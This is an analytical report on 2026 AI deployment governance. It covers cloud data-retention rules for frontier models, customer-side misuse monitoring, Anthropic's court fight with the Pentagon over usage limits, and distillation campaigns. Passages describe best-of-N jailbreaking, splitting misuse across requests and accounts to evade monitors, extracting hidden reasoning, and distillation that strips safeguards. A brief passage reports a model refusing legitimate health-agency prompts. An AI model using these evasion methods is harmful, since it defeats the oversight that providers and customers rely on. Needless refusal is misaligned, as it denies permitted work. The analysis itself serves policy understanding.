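Contracts on Foundry also vary by model. A company deploying Claude for the first time accepts the marketplace terms and selects its industry from a menu, but Anthropic learns little from the answer unless it checks it. Microsoft sells xAI's Grok models under its own agreement, but says its supplementary terms give xAI the right to enforce xAI's acceptable use policy directly against customers.

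### The retention rule of June 2026

Until June 2026, Bedrock's customers could assume that a model's developer would never see their prompts. InfoQ reports that this guarantee had helped Bedrock pass companies' procurement and legal reviews.

Fable 5's 30-day storage rule ended that assumption on 9 June. Anthropic applied the rule to a new category of "Covered Models", whose abilities it considered dangerous enough to need extra safeguards. It added a clause to its own terms that overrides any earlier promise of zero data retention for these models. On Bedrock, customers had to choose a mode that allowed AWS to share their data with Anthropic. AWS warned in its launch announcement that the data "will leave AWS's data and security boundary".

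The companies' documents differed on where the data would go. A comparison by ConductAtlas (2026) shows that AWS changed its service terms on the same day, so that customers who opted in instructed AWS to transfer their content to Anthropic. But Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026), in force from that date, stated that Bedrock customers' retained data would stay in AWS. Securosis, a security research firm, suggested that both could be true if Anthropic's systems and reviewers read the text in AWS's storage. The word "transfer" in AWS's terms fits that explanation poorly, and a contract is better evidence of what customers had permitted than a help page. Neither document establishes how much text Anthropic received.

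The rule also had a gap for requests that fell back from Fable to Opus 4.8. The June version of AWS's *Data retention* specified that the rules for Opus applied to its answer, so Anthropic could see the request that had raised suspicion but did not receive the answer the customer got.

Customers objected at once. One German user called the change a "deal breaker", and a user with health data asked whether Anthropic would sign the contract that American law requires before a company can receive patients' records. Securosis complained that AWS had given security teams no warning and that anyone with a suitable key could turn on sharing for a whole account with one command. Microsoft objected too, according to PYMNTS's *Microsoft Balks at Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 Data Retention Policy*. European customers of Foundry had a related complaint. InfoQ's *Claude Reaches GA on Microsoft Foundry*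 (2026) quotes a consultant whose client, a large Dutch bank, didn't allow Anthropic's models there because Anthropic handled the data and couldn't guarantee the data would stay in Europe.

OpenAI took advantage of the dispute. On 19 August, in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), it announced that it would keep offering zero data retention for its most advanced models and previewed a way to look for misuse across requests without keeping those requests.

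### Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Anthropic gave way on 1 September. Its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system in which the logs can stay in the customer's own cloud storage, encrypted with keys the customer controls. Anthropic's automated monitors search a rolling window of recent traffic for attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons and for signs of stolen credentials. They send any warning directly to the customer, whose own staff investigate, so no Anthropic employee has to read anything. Anthropic developed the system with more than 100 customers, including some of the largest American banks, and charges nothing for it.

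AWS removed the clause about transferring data to Anthropic from its service terms on the same day, according to a second comparison by ConductAtlas. AWS's documentation now calls the sharing mode "legacy" and states that choosing it doesn't send anything to a developer. It is less clear whether Google Cloud has dropped its requirement. Its page on abuse monitoring still tells customers that they must share their data with Anthropic to use Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The page also covers Gemini 4 Argon, which Google released at the end of September, but the sentence about sharing names only the June models, so Google may have forgotten to update it.

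The new system was not ready when Anthropic announced it. In the meantime, eligible customers can use Fable with zero data retention for their own internal applications. Anthropic's *Covered Models* extended this offer to Fable 5.2 in November, and on Bedrock it lasts until 31 December 2026. For up to four months, some of Anthropic's largest customers can therefore use its strongest public model without the records that Anthropic described in June as necessary for detecting serious misuse. Anthropic's real-time classifiers still check every request, and it can withdraw the arrangement if it finds misuse. The risk may well be small for a bank's internal software, but Anthropic justified retention partly by pointing to criminals who steal large companies' credentials, and a bank's credentials are especially attractive to thieves.

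Despite the concession, Anthropic's June policy still applies to non-enterprise subscribers, PYMNTS reports in *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback*. The article also notes that Anthropic earns most of its revenue from businesses and was preparing to sell shares to the public. A safety rule that drives away a developer's best customers is hard to maintain when a rival doesn't impose it.

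### Privacy against detection

Retention makes confidential text available to people who would otherwise never see it. A law firm's prompts can contain privileged material, and a drug company's can contain safety reports that only certain trained staff may read. A company that lets another party store such data may have to notify all its customers and amend their contracts. Flagged text can also stay in storage much longer than 30 days. PYMNTS reported in June that Anthropic kept it for up to two years.

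The September change does little to answer some of the objections. Securosis pointed out that retained data would be subject to the US CLOUD Act, which lets American authorities demand data from American companies even when they store it abroad. Moving the logs from Anthropic to AWS makes little difference to a German company with that worry, because AWS is also American. Encryption keys that only the customer controls might help more, but Anthropic's monitors have to read the text to analyse it.

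Data retention is meant to expose patterns across requests. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026) gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request in the hope that one will get through. If each version has a one-in-500 chance, an attacker who tries 500 has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.998^500 ≈ 0.63). A classifier that examines each version separately can't detect that it is part of a series.

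That example doesn't fully justify storing text, however, because a provider could count the blocked requests from each account and suspend those with hundreds. The argument for storing text is stronger when attackers divide espionage or extortion into innocent-looking requests, because the provider would then have no blocked requests to count. Even then, 30 days may be too short to catch an attacker who spreads the work over several months.

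OpenAI's proposed system, Private Safety Processing, would detect such patterns and send the company a narrow safety signal without exposing the customer's text, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). Nobody outside OpenAI could check this claim when the system was previewed, because the company planned to publish the technical details only when the rollout began in September, as The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* pointed out. Even under zero data retention, OpenAI keeps images that appear to show child sexual abuse, because American law requires it to report them.

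It is hard to say how much the June rule improved safety. Anthropic says it has seen substantial evidence of attempted misuse, including the theft of enterprise credentials, but the announcement gives no figure for cases that real-time classifiers missed and stored logs revealed. Customers can see the rule's drawbacks in their own contracts, but without that figure they have to take its benefit largely on trust.

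### Who receives the warning

OpenAI's system sends its warning to OpenAI, while Anthropic's sends it to the customer. Anthropic's choice works well when the customer is a victim of the misuse, but badly if they are responsible for it.

Suppose a thief copies an access key from a programmer at a bank and uses it at night to attack other companies. Anthropic would see unusual traffic from a legitimate customer and might not be able to explain it. The bank can find out within minutes that the programmer was asleep, and it has a strong incentive to cancel the key. Warning the bank directly is probably faster than asking Anthropic's staff to investigate and then contact the bank.

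This depends on someone reading the warning. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* says that companies will have to staff the alert queue themselves. A large bank has people on duty all night, but a firm with 40 employees may not check it until Monday. A thief who has taken over the firm's whole cloud account might also be able to delete the logs, because the account controls their storage. Anthropic could reduce that danger by requiring storage that nobody can erase for 30 days, though the announcement doesn't mention one.

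If a thief switched on a company's AI services, nobody there is expecting a warning about Claude. Bedrock's ordinary rules may offer more protection in this case, because AWS keeps the traffic from Fable, may review it, and can suspend an account whose owner doesn't answer AWS's emails.

A harder case is a dishonest employee, such as an engineer at the same bank who uses its account to write malicious software for a friend. The bank knows what the engineer works on and can question or dismiss them. Banks already monitor their staff for this kind of behaviour, and many of Anthropic's customers asked for help extending that monitoring to AI agents. The system fails if the engineer is on the team that receives the warnings. It may also fail if the bank dismisses the engineer quietly to avoid embarrassment, because Anthropic would then have no reason to investigate when the same person opened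 a personal account.

Anthropic also loses information that could protect other customers. If the engineer found a new jailbreak, the bank's security team would see the successful prompts, but Anthropic might not. If it did not, it could not train its classifiers to block the method or look for it elsewhere. The announcement does not mention any requirement for customers to report what they find. Reporting would be a modest burden, since the bank could remove its confidential text and send only the part that defeated the safeguards.

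The system is weakest when the customer's own business breaks the terms. The Chinese studio that used Claude to impersonate people on its dating apps would have received warnings about its own fraud. It could have ignored them or used them to learn which prompts to reword. Anthropic's real-time classifiers would have blocked little in its role-play prompts.

Anthropic can keep such customers out by deciding who is eligible, and a studio like that one would be unlikely to pass as a major bank. This shifts much of the work of enforcement from monitoring customers to vetting them. Anthropic has said it wants to make the system broadly available, and vetting will become harder as the system spreads beyond the companies that helped design it. AWS's current arrangement for ordinary Bedrock customers is safer in this respect, because AWS staff review flagged text and the customer can't simply dismiss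 the warning. But AWS earns money from the customers it reviews, and its reviewers may know less than Anthropic's about new ways of misusing Claude.

Anthropic could close part of this gap without reading any prompts. It already receives classifier scores without the accompanying text when some of its smaller models run on Microsoft's computers. If it also received the number and type of serious warnings each customer got, but not the customer's text, it could identify and question a customer that had received 50 and done nothing.

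### Apps that pass access on

The bank uses Claude for its own work, but many customers build products for other people, and some of those people build products too. Anthropic's terms on Bedrock allow customers to power their own products with Claude but forbid them to resell access without approval. The difference is clear for the estate agents' app, but much less clear for a general chat app that passes every prompt to Claude almost unchanged, because offering such a product is close to reselling access.

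Companies try to pass the developer's rules on to customers by contract. Google's addendum requires resellers to impose equivalent duties on certain customers and to give Google the right to enforce them directly. IPsoft, which sells business software with AI features, has a contract that requires its customers to follow Google's and Anthropic's terms. These clauses give companies a reason to comply, since companies can be identified and located and have money to lose. They are of little use against an individual user whom only the app's operator can identify.

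Exemptions from monitoring can pass to a company's customers in the same way. GitHub offers programmers a coding assistant that uses models from several developers. According to a mirrored copy of its documentation, GitHub has a zero data retention agreement with Anthropic and is exempt from Google's prompt logging. If so, GitHub's exemptions cover the work of many programmers whom neither Anthropic nor Google has vetted. Anthropic now also lets the makers of certain products built on Claude offer zero data retention for Fable to their eligible business customers, on terms agreed with Anthropic. It relies at least partly on those makers to know who the customers are.

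Data retention can also affect people who may not expect it. AWS makes a programming tool called Kiro that runs on Bedrock. Since 1 September, AWS has warned users in Kiro's terms that it may store and review what they write when they choose certain models. A programmer who switches from Opus to Fable in a menu may therefore let AWS store and review their code.

Model aggregators such as OpenRouter make patterns of misuse harder to find. When an aggregator divides one person's requests among several clouds, each cloud receives only some of them, and only the aggregator has the complete record, if it keeps one. Networks of fraudulent accounts split up requests deliberately to get the same effect.

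Developers could ask apps and aggregators to attach a random identifier to each user's requests and keep it the same across clouds. Anthropic could then notice a suspicious user without learning their name, and ask the app to close that account. This would have helped with the estate agent in the opening example, because the agent's employer and the app's maker both had reason to cooperate. But a dishonest app could evade detection by giving the same user a new identifier every day.

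## When the customer is a government that rejects the terms

Anthropic can threaten to cut off an app or a bank that breaks its rules. In early 2026 it got into a dispute with the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. Anthropic couldn't monitor this customer, and the department could punish it in return. Anthropic's terms prohibited two uses of Claude, and the department wanted both prohibitions removed. When Anthropic kept them, the department declared the company a risk to national security.

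### "All lawful uses"

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in November 2024 through the software company Palantir, according to *Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling*. The defence department has had its own models, called Claude Gov, since March 2025. Anthropic loosened its Usage Policy for the department, and by January 2026 the policy allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, according to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). The policy always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, which roughly means weapons that attack without a person choosing the target.

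In autumn 2025, Anthropic and the Defense Department discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's internal AI platform. The department asked Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put such a clause into every contract for AI services. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions, but not those two.

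Under such a clause, the law is the only limit on use, and the customer's own lawyers are usually the first to decide what the law allows. A developer that signs it can no longer exclude a lawful use from its safety claim just because it hasn't tested the model for that use. Anthropic hadn't tested Claude for either of the uses its terms prohibited. In its complaint, reproduced in *Anthropic sues over supply chain risk designation*, the company also said it had no confidence that Claude would work reliably or safely in lethal autonomous warfare.

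On 24 February Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label that excludes a supplier from sensitive government systems. He also said he might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Claude was dangerous and the second that it was indispensable. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

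At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and forbade military contractors to do any business with Anthropic. The formal determinations, made under two statutes, are dated 3 March. Anthropic (2026) says in its appeal brief that the notice arrived on 4 March. That morning Emil Michael, the under secretary who had both negotiated with Anthropic and written the department's risk assessment, emailed Amodei about a new draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

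### Limits in the weights and limits on paper

Anthropic protects the commercial version of Claude with trained refusals, real-time safeguards and the Usage Policy. On Claude Gov, the real-time safeguards only record a risk score for each prompt. They can't block anything, and Anthropic can't see the scores. Lin's order calls the policy "a purely contractual limit" because Anthropic can't enforce it by technical means or directly see how the department uses the model.

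In court, Anthropic relied on its lack of control over Claude. Michael's risk assessment had warned that the company might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. In April Anthropic told the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, that it couldn't manipulate Claude once the model was on the Pentagon's classified networks, Newsday reported. Lin had similar evidence, which the government didn't rebut, that a deployed Claude model doesn't change on its own and that Anthropic can't access it, alter it, shut it down or read the prompts. To change its behaviour, Anthropic would have to train a replacement, which the department and its cloud suppliers would test before using.

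This was a good defence against the charge of sabotage, but it was also an admission that Anthropic couldn't enforce its terms. If the department had used Claude to track millions of Americans, Anthropic couldn't have detected it or switched the model off.

The D.C. Circuit nevertheless upheld the designation on 25 September, partly because Anthropic's restrictions had worked. *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon’s Claude ban* (Deutscher, 2026) quotes the court's finding that Anthropic "encodes restrictions into Claude" and that these had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked.

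The court's finding is compatible with Anthropic's filings because they concern different limits. Limits trained into a model still apply when it runs on a customer's own network, where the developer can't monitor its use or suspend the customer. Suppose an analyst on a classified network asks Claude to combine phone and location records covering a whole American city. If Claude has been trained to refuse such requests, it will refuse this one as it would on Anthropic's own computers, because the effects of training are in the weights. Anthropic won't learn of the refusal and can't override it. If Claude complies, the analyst has breached the contract, and Anthropic won't learn of that either.

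Anthropic's lack of access also makes an unwanted refusal harder to fix. In 2025, Anthropic's models refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a civilian health agency, and Anthropic worked with the agency and outside partners to fix this. On a classified network, Anthropic might need to supply a new model. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail, which can happen without any action by Anthropic.

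However, the CDC case is weak evidence about what Claude Gov would do. The agency was using the commercial model, which has live safeguards as well as trained refusals, so a separate classifier may have blocked the prompts. Lin describes no other case of refused government prompts. According to Anthropic's undisputed evidence, government customers had given it only positive feedback about Claude's performance, apart from the argument over terms.

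Trained refusals are also poorly suited to enforcing these two prohibitions. Whether a weapon is autonomous depends on the whole system, and a model that identifies vehicles in a drone's video can't determine whether an officer will check its answer before the drone fires. A model that summarises one person's messages may have no sign that other copies are summarising everybody else's. Anthropic could train Claude to refuse all work on targeting or intercepted messages, but Claude would then refuse much of what the contract allowed. Whoever holds the weights may also be able to remove a refusal by further training.

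A developer that can't monitor a customer can still ask questions, but here doing so counted against Anthropic. In his assessment, Michael complained that Anthropic's leadership had questioned the use of Claude during active military operations. He later explained that an Anthropic executive had made a comment to one of the department's software suppliers. Amodei told the department that Anthropic had no objection to that use, and Lin found no sign that the company had tried to stop it. Suppliers will probably ask fewer questions if they expect the government to treat them as hostile for asking.

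### Two courts, two statutes

Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts because each statute has its own route of appeal. Judge Lin in San Francisco suspended the measures on 26 March. The D.C. Circuit declined on 8 April to suspend the other designation while it heard the case. MeriTalk reported that the judges weighed the financial harm to "a single private company" against having courts manage how the military obtains AI during a conflict.

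Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. Her case concerned a 2010 procurement law that defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that an adversary may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. She held that the law is aimed at covert acts, and that openly insisting on contract terms doesn't make a company a potential saboteur. By then the government no longer claimed that Anthropic could interfere with a deployed model, and argued instead that the company might secretly "poison" a future one. Lin replied that many software suppliers could attempt this, and that the department tests each model and decides when to install it.

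She also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and that it had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. Part of her evidence was that the government kept seeking Anthropic's help. She cites April news reports that the National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, had begun to deploy Mythos.

The D.C. Circuit ruled 2–1 against Anthropic under a different law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Neomi Rao, found "ample support" for the department's conclusion that Claude posed a risk the law covers, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*. At the May hearing, both judges had stressed how unpredictable such models are. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block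 US Supply-Risk Label* quotes Rao calling the technology "a fundamental black box". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read the 2018 law, much as Lin had read the older one, as aimed at sabotage and manipulation rather than at a contractor that openly enforces its terms.

Deutscher attributes the conflicting outcomes to the two statutes, but the courts also disagreed about whether the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. Lin concluded that it had, relying heavily on Hegseth's and Trump's statements. The D.C. majority concluded that the department had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term the department considered essential.

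The majority's reasoning could apply well beyond Anthropic. Every major developer trains refusals into its models, and the government conceded before Lin that Claude is no riskier than any other black-box model. If trained restrictions help make a supplier a security risk, a developer that wants government work has a reason to train in fewer of them, or at least to agree on them with the customer first.

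On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Lin's ruling blocks the government-wide ban and Hegseth's order against doing any business with Anthropic. The designation under the 2018 law remains in effect, so the military and its contractors can't use Claude for defence work.

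The Pentagon has largely replaced Claude. Its chief technology officer said in September that it had moved about 90% of its classified AI work to other suppliers and expected to move the rest by the end of that month (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). A Pentagon memorandum of 5 March had allowed 180 days, until 1 September, for removing Anthropic's products. Changing models therefore took more than six months, even with the Pentagon's resources.

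### Who should set the limits

The government argues that elected officials, and the people they appoint, should decide how the military uses its tools. Voters can remove a president and Congress can rewrite surveillance law, but neither can vote on Anthropic's Usage Policy, which the company can change when it likes. The D.C. majority agreed that the President and the Secretary should balance the risks.

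Michael said that at a meeting in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders expected the department to call them in real time if it needed an exception to one of the prohibitions. An officer under attack can't wait for a company to respond. If several suppliers had different prohibitions, commanders would also have to remember which model could do what. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, criticises Lin for giving too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when a critical supplier reserves control over lawful uses.

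Amodei accepted that the department, not a private company, makes military decisions, and said Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. He defended the two prohibitions on different grounds. He defended the one on autonomous weapons by arguing that Claude isn't reliable enough yet. A manufacturer is well placed to judge that, though better models could eventually change the judgement. The department could also challenge it by running its own tests on Claude.

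On surveillance, Amodei argued partly that Claude might collect more about Americans than the user intended, but mainly that AI allows surveillance on a scale that existing law was not written to address. Better testing wouldn't answer the main objection. In raising it, Anthropic also comes closest to replacing elected lawmakers' judgement with its own, because it would prohibit something they have not. Anthropic replies that declining to sell isn't governing, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

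That offer answers much of the government's case. The government's argument about accountability is a good reason to buy from somebody else, which Lin agreed the department was free to do. It doesn't justify barring a firm that sells boots to the army from using Claude for its payroll, and the government conceded that Hegseth had no legal basis for that part of his order. Subcontractors are a harder problem because their software may bring Claude into a military system indirectly. The department argued that its ordinary purchasing powers didn't adequately cover them. Lin thought that existing rules probably did, and noted that the problem didn't appear in Michael's assessment.

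Other developers were more accommodating. Hegseth told Anthropic in February that the department had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns. OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon as the break with Anthropic became public. Under Hegseth's January order, new contracts must include the "any lawful use" clause. OpenAI and the department had reportedly also agreed on a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in a leaked internal memo. Amodei was criticising a rival that had just taken his customer, so his view deserves somewhat less weight.

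A safety layer's ability to enforce restrictions depends on where it runs and who sees its results. If OpenAI's staff could see the alerts and suspend access, OpenAI would have more control than Anthropic had over Claude Gov. If the layer ran on a closed network and reported only to the department, it would give OpenAI little more control than Anthropic got from risk scores it couldn't read. In either case, a filter that blocked a lawful request would be hard to reconcile with a contract that permits all lawful requests. Some OpenAI and Google employees, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit.

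Constantin reports that a presidential memorandum in June 2026 required suppliers to get the government's approval before disabling, degrading or modifying a model that the armed forces depend on. The rule changed little for models on classified networks, where Anthropic already couldn't do any of those things. It matters more where the developer still runs the model and could otherwise suspend a customer that broke its terms. A developer that sells to the American military now has to settle its limits before delivery, while the military can still test the model and turn it down.

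## Copying a model's abilities from its answers

When a developer cuts off a customer, the customer keeps the answers it has already received. It can train its own model on them, and the developer has no control over that model. This is called distillation, and it gets around a restriction without requiring access to the original model's weights.

### How distillation works

Suppose a company wants to make its own model (the student) better at programming by training it on another model's (the teacher's) answers. It sends the teacher 100,000 programming problems, discards the answers that fail a test, and fine-tunes the student on the remaining problems and answers. Fine-tuning adjusts the student's weights to make it more likely to produce the teacher's answer to each problem. With enough varied examples, the student also improves on problems outside the set.

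Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, explains that student models traditionally learned from the probabilities a teacher model gave to all its possible outputs. API users usually get only text. The most valuable text is the chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning a model writes before its final answer, because the student can learn the method from it as well as the result. Developers usually hide the full chain of thought from users.

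The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, describes in its briefing *Adversarial Distillation* how people also ask a teacher model to criticise another model's reasoning, or to grade answers and explain the grades. A company can use these grades in reinforcement learning, in which the student tries many answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

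The teacher's classifiers stay on the developer's computers, so the student runs without them. The terms of service bind whoever opened the account, perhaps under a false name, but not the people who later use the student. Banning the account stops new answers, but the student keeps what it has learned. A developer that detects distillation late can't reverse it, though its safety claim may assume that it can.

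### Whether the safeguards survive

A company that wants to copy a model's programming skill collects its answers about programming. Few of those are refusals, so the student model trained on them has few examples from which it could learn to refuse.

*Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs* (2025) measured the effect of distillation on safety on a small scale. The researchers trained LLaMA-3 8B, a small open-weight model, on answers from the medical model Meditron-7B, then tested all three models on 50 harmful medical prompts. The distilled model gave unsafe answers to 43, compared with 33 for Meditron and 23 for the original LLaMA. Meditron was not a very safe teacher, however, and its figures are hard to reconcile, since it reportedly gave unsafe answers to 66% of the prompts but failed to refuse only 14%.

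*Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) found the same tendency across several model families. The student models had already been refusing harmful requests, but after learning harmless tasks from a teacher model, they complied with more of them, even as they got better at following instructions. The researchers used LoRA, which trains a small add-on instead of all the weights, so the effect of full training may be larger or smaller.

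A student model can learn safety behaviour from its teacher if someone deliberately trains it to. *SafeSteer* (2026) used a teacher that refused almost everything, including harmless requests, and produced students that learned its safety behaviour without the excessive refusals. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) still found a gap in safety between teachers and students when the students were being trained on safety. Safety behaviour might also transfer by accident. *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (2026) describes earlier work in which students picked up a teacher's hidden traits from unrelated data, though the medical study gives little reason to expect refusals to spread that way.

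The student's safeguards therefore depend mostly on its owner. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek had Claude write inoffensive alternatives to questions about dissidents and Communist Party leaders, probably to train its own models to avoid those subjects. A company that can do this can also train a model to refuse requests about bioweapons. Anthropic is probably right that distilled models won't keep Claude's safeguards, but their owners may add others.

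### 24,000 accounts

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 13 million to MiniMax. All three wanted to copy Claude's skill at reasoning, programming or using software tools.

Those figures add up to about 16.55 million exchanges, or roughly 700 per account. Spread over a month, that would be 23 a day, which a programmer could easily reach in ordinary work. A limit low enough to stop the average fraudulent account would also stop many honest customers. The companies could also open more accounts. If Anthropic had capped each account at 350 exchanges, the same campaigns would have needed about 47,000 accounts instead of 24,000. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) similarly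 treats such measures as limits on the number of queries an attacker can afford.

The number of exchanges per account varied widely around the average. Anthropic says Moonshot used hundreds of accounts, so those accounts must have averaged more than 3,400 exchanges each. A per-account limit would have hindered Moonshot more than the others.

Like the volume of requests, the individual prompts revealed little. One typical prompt was a request for Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its conclusions with complete reasoning. It became suspicious only when tens of thousands of variations arrived from hundreds of accounts. DeepSeek's accounts also shared payment methods and sent requests in coordinated patterns. Relays made such patterns harder to see. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of unrelated customers.

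Anthropic identified the companies from IP addresses, technical data attached to the requests and, in some cases, information from other firms. It says the data led to particular researchers at DeepSeek and matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. This would be strong evidence, but Anthropic didn't publish the underlying records, so outsiders can't check it.

Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic launched a new model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Anthropic either let the campaign continue in order to study it or couldn't stop it quickly.

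### The government's accusations

White House science and technology director Michael Kratsios addressed the issue in a memorandum on 23 April. He described "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" run mainly from China through tens of thousands of proxy accounts, as quoted by Asia Times. He named no companies, according to Defense One (2026). He promised that the government would share information with American developers, help them develop defences and explore ways to hold the copiers accountable, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*.

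In advisory AA26-251A, published on 8 September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024. The agencies called distillation the "critical core" of these companies' model development. For example, they said Moonshot had used data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model, and that MiniMax had tried to trick Claude Code into treating itself as a MiniMax product.

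The agencies said the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns, but SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) points out that they gave no direct evidence of this. Some of the advisory's dates are also wrong or badly explained. The advisory lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but those two came out in August and September 2025, months after R1. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models. Their list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, which OpenAI lets anyone download, so Moonshot could have used it without any evasion.

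DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). China's foreign ministry called the accusations unfounded. Chen and Li (*China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, 2026) report for the state-run Global Times that the commerce ministry called distillation a neutral technique that American companies use too, and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese firms.

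### How much ability the copies gained

The commerce ministry is right that distillation is common. Sokhansanj cites Elon Musk's testimony that his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to some extent and that AI companies generally do this to each other. Anthropic acknowledges that developers routinely distil their own models to make cheaper ones, but objects to the false accounts and the breach of its terms.

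The accusers also compete with the companies they accuse, and Anthropic used its disclosure to defend American export controls on advanced chips. These interests give little reason to doubt Anthropic's count of accounts, which it could take from its own records, but more reason to doubt its judgement that the Chinese companies' progress depends "in significant part" on American models. Even Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, which favours sanctions, acknowledges that the public record doesn't show how central distillation is to any one company's work.

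Sokhansanj points out that DeepSeek had far fewer exchanges with Claude than the other two but makes some of China's most powerful models. This suggests that distillation from Claude wasn't essential to DeepSeek. It is weaker evidence about distillation in general, because the count includes only exchanges Anthropic detected, and the advisory accuses DeepSeek of also using three other American companies' models. The number of exchanges is also a poor measure of what a student model learns. According to *DistillGuard* (2026), a few thousand queries costing tens of dollars can be enough to copy abilities, though its examples are small early chatbots.

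The timing also casts doubt on the claim about Kimi K3. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that researchers were already complaining about the lack of evidence on 23 July. By then, Fable 5 had been on public sale for less than four weeks in total because of the export directive. MiniMax's quick change of target shows that a company can start collecting answers within a day, so Moonshot could have used Fable in the last stages of training. But K3 must have got most of its ability from somewhere else, possibly including older American models.

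The White House memorandum concedes that distilled models "do not replicate the full performance of the original". They may still become very capable, because training can continue after distillation. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that models trained with both distillation and reinforcement learning performed best. This makes it hard to tell how much of a finished model's ability came from the original model. The clearest test would be to train the same model twice, with and without the original model's answers, but only the accused companies could do that for their own models.

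For a safety claim, the important question is whether distillation transfers dangerous abilities. *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned in September that Z.AI's GLM-5.3 rivalled Claude Mythos at hacking. *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the agencies accuse Z.AI of copying GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, but not Mythos. Vetting may have kept Mythos's answers away from Z.AI, but if Anthropic's comparison is right, it didn't prevent a rival from building a model with similar hacking ability. Nobody has shown publicly whether distillation from the less restricted models contributed to that ability.

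### What the defences have achieved

Anthropic has built classifiers to detect distillation and tools to detect coordination among many accounts. These found the campaigns it disclosed in February, but only after millions of exchanges. Fable 5 launched in June with a classifier meant to block attempts to copy it, but if the advisory is right, Moonshot still extracted a significant amount of data. Developers haven't published how many campaigns they stop early or how much a typical copier collects first, so outsiders can't tell whether detection is improving.

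Hiding the chain of thought has not been reliable either. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes people who began extracting its models' hidden reasoning in the first week of July 2026. They manipulated their interactions with the models until the hidden text could be reproduced, without breaking its encryption or entering a database. *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) reports that OpenAI linked part of the campaign to Moonshot but offered no hard evidence.

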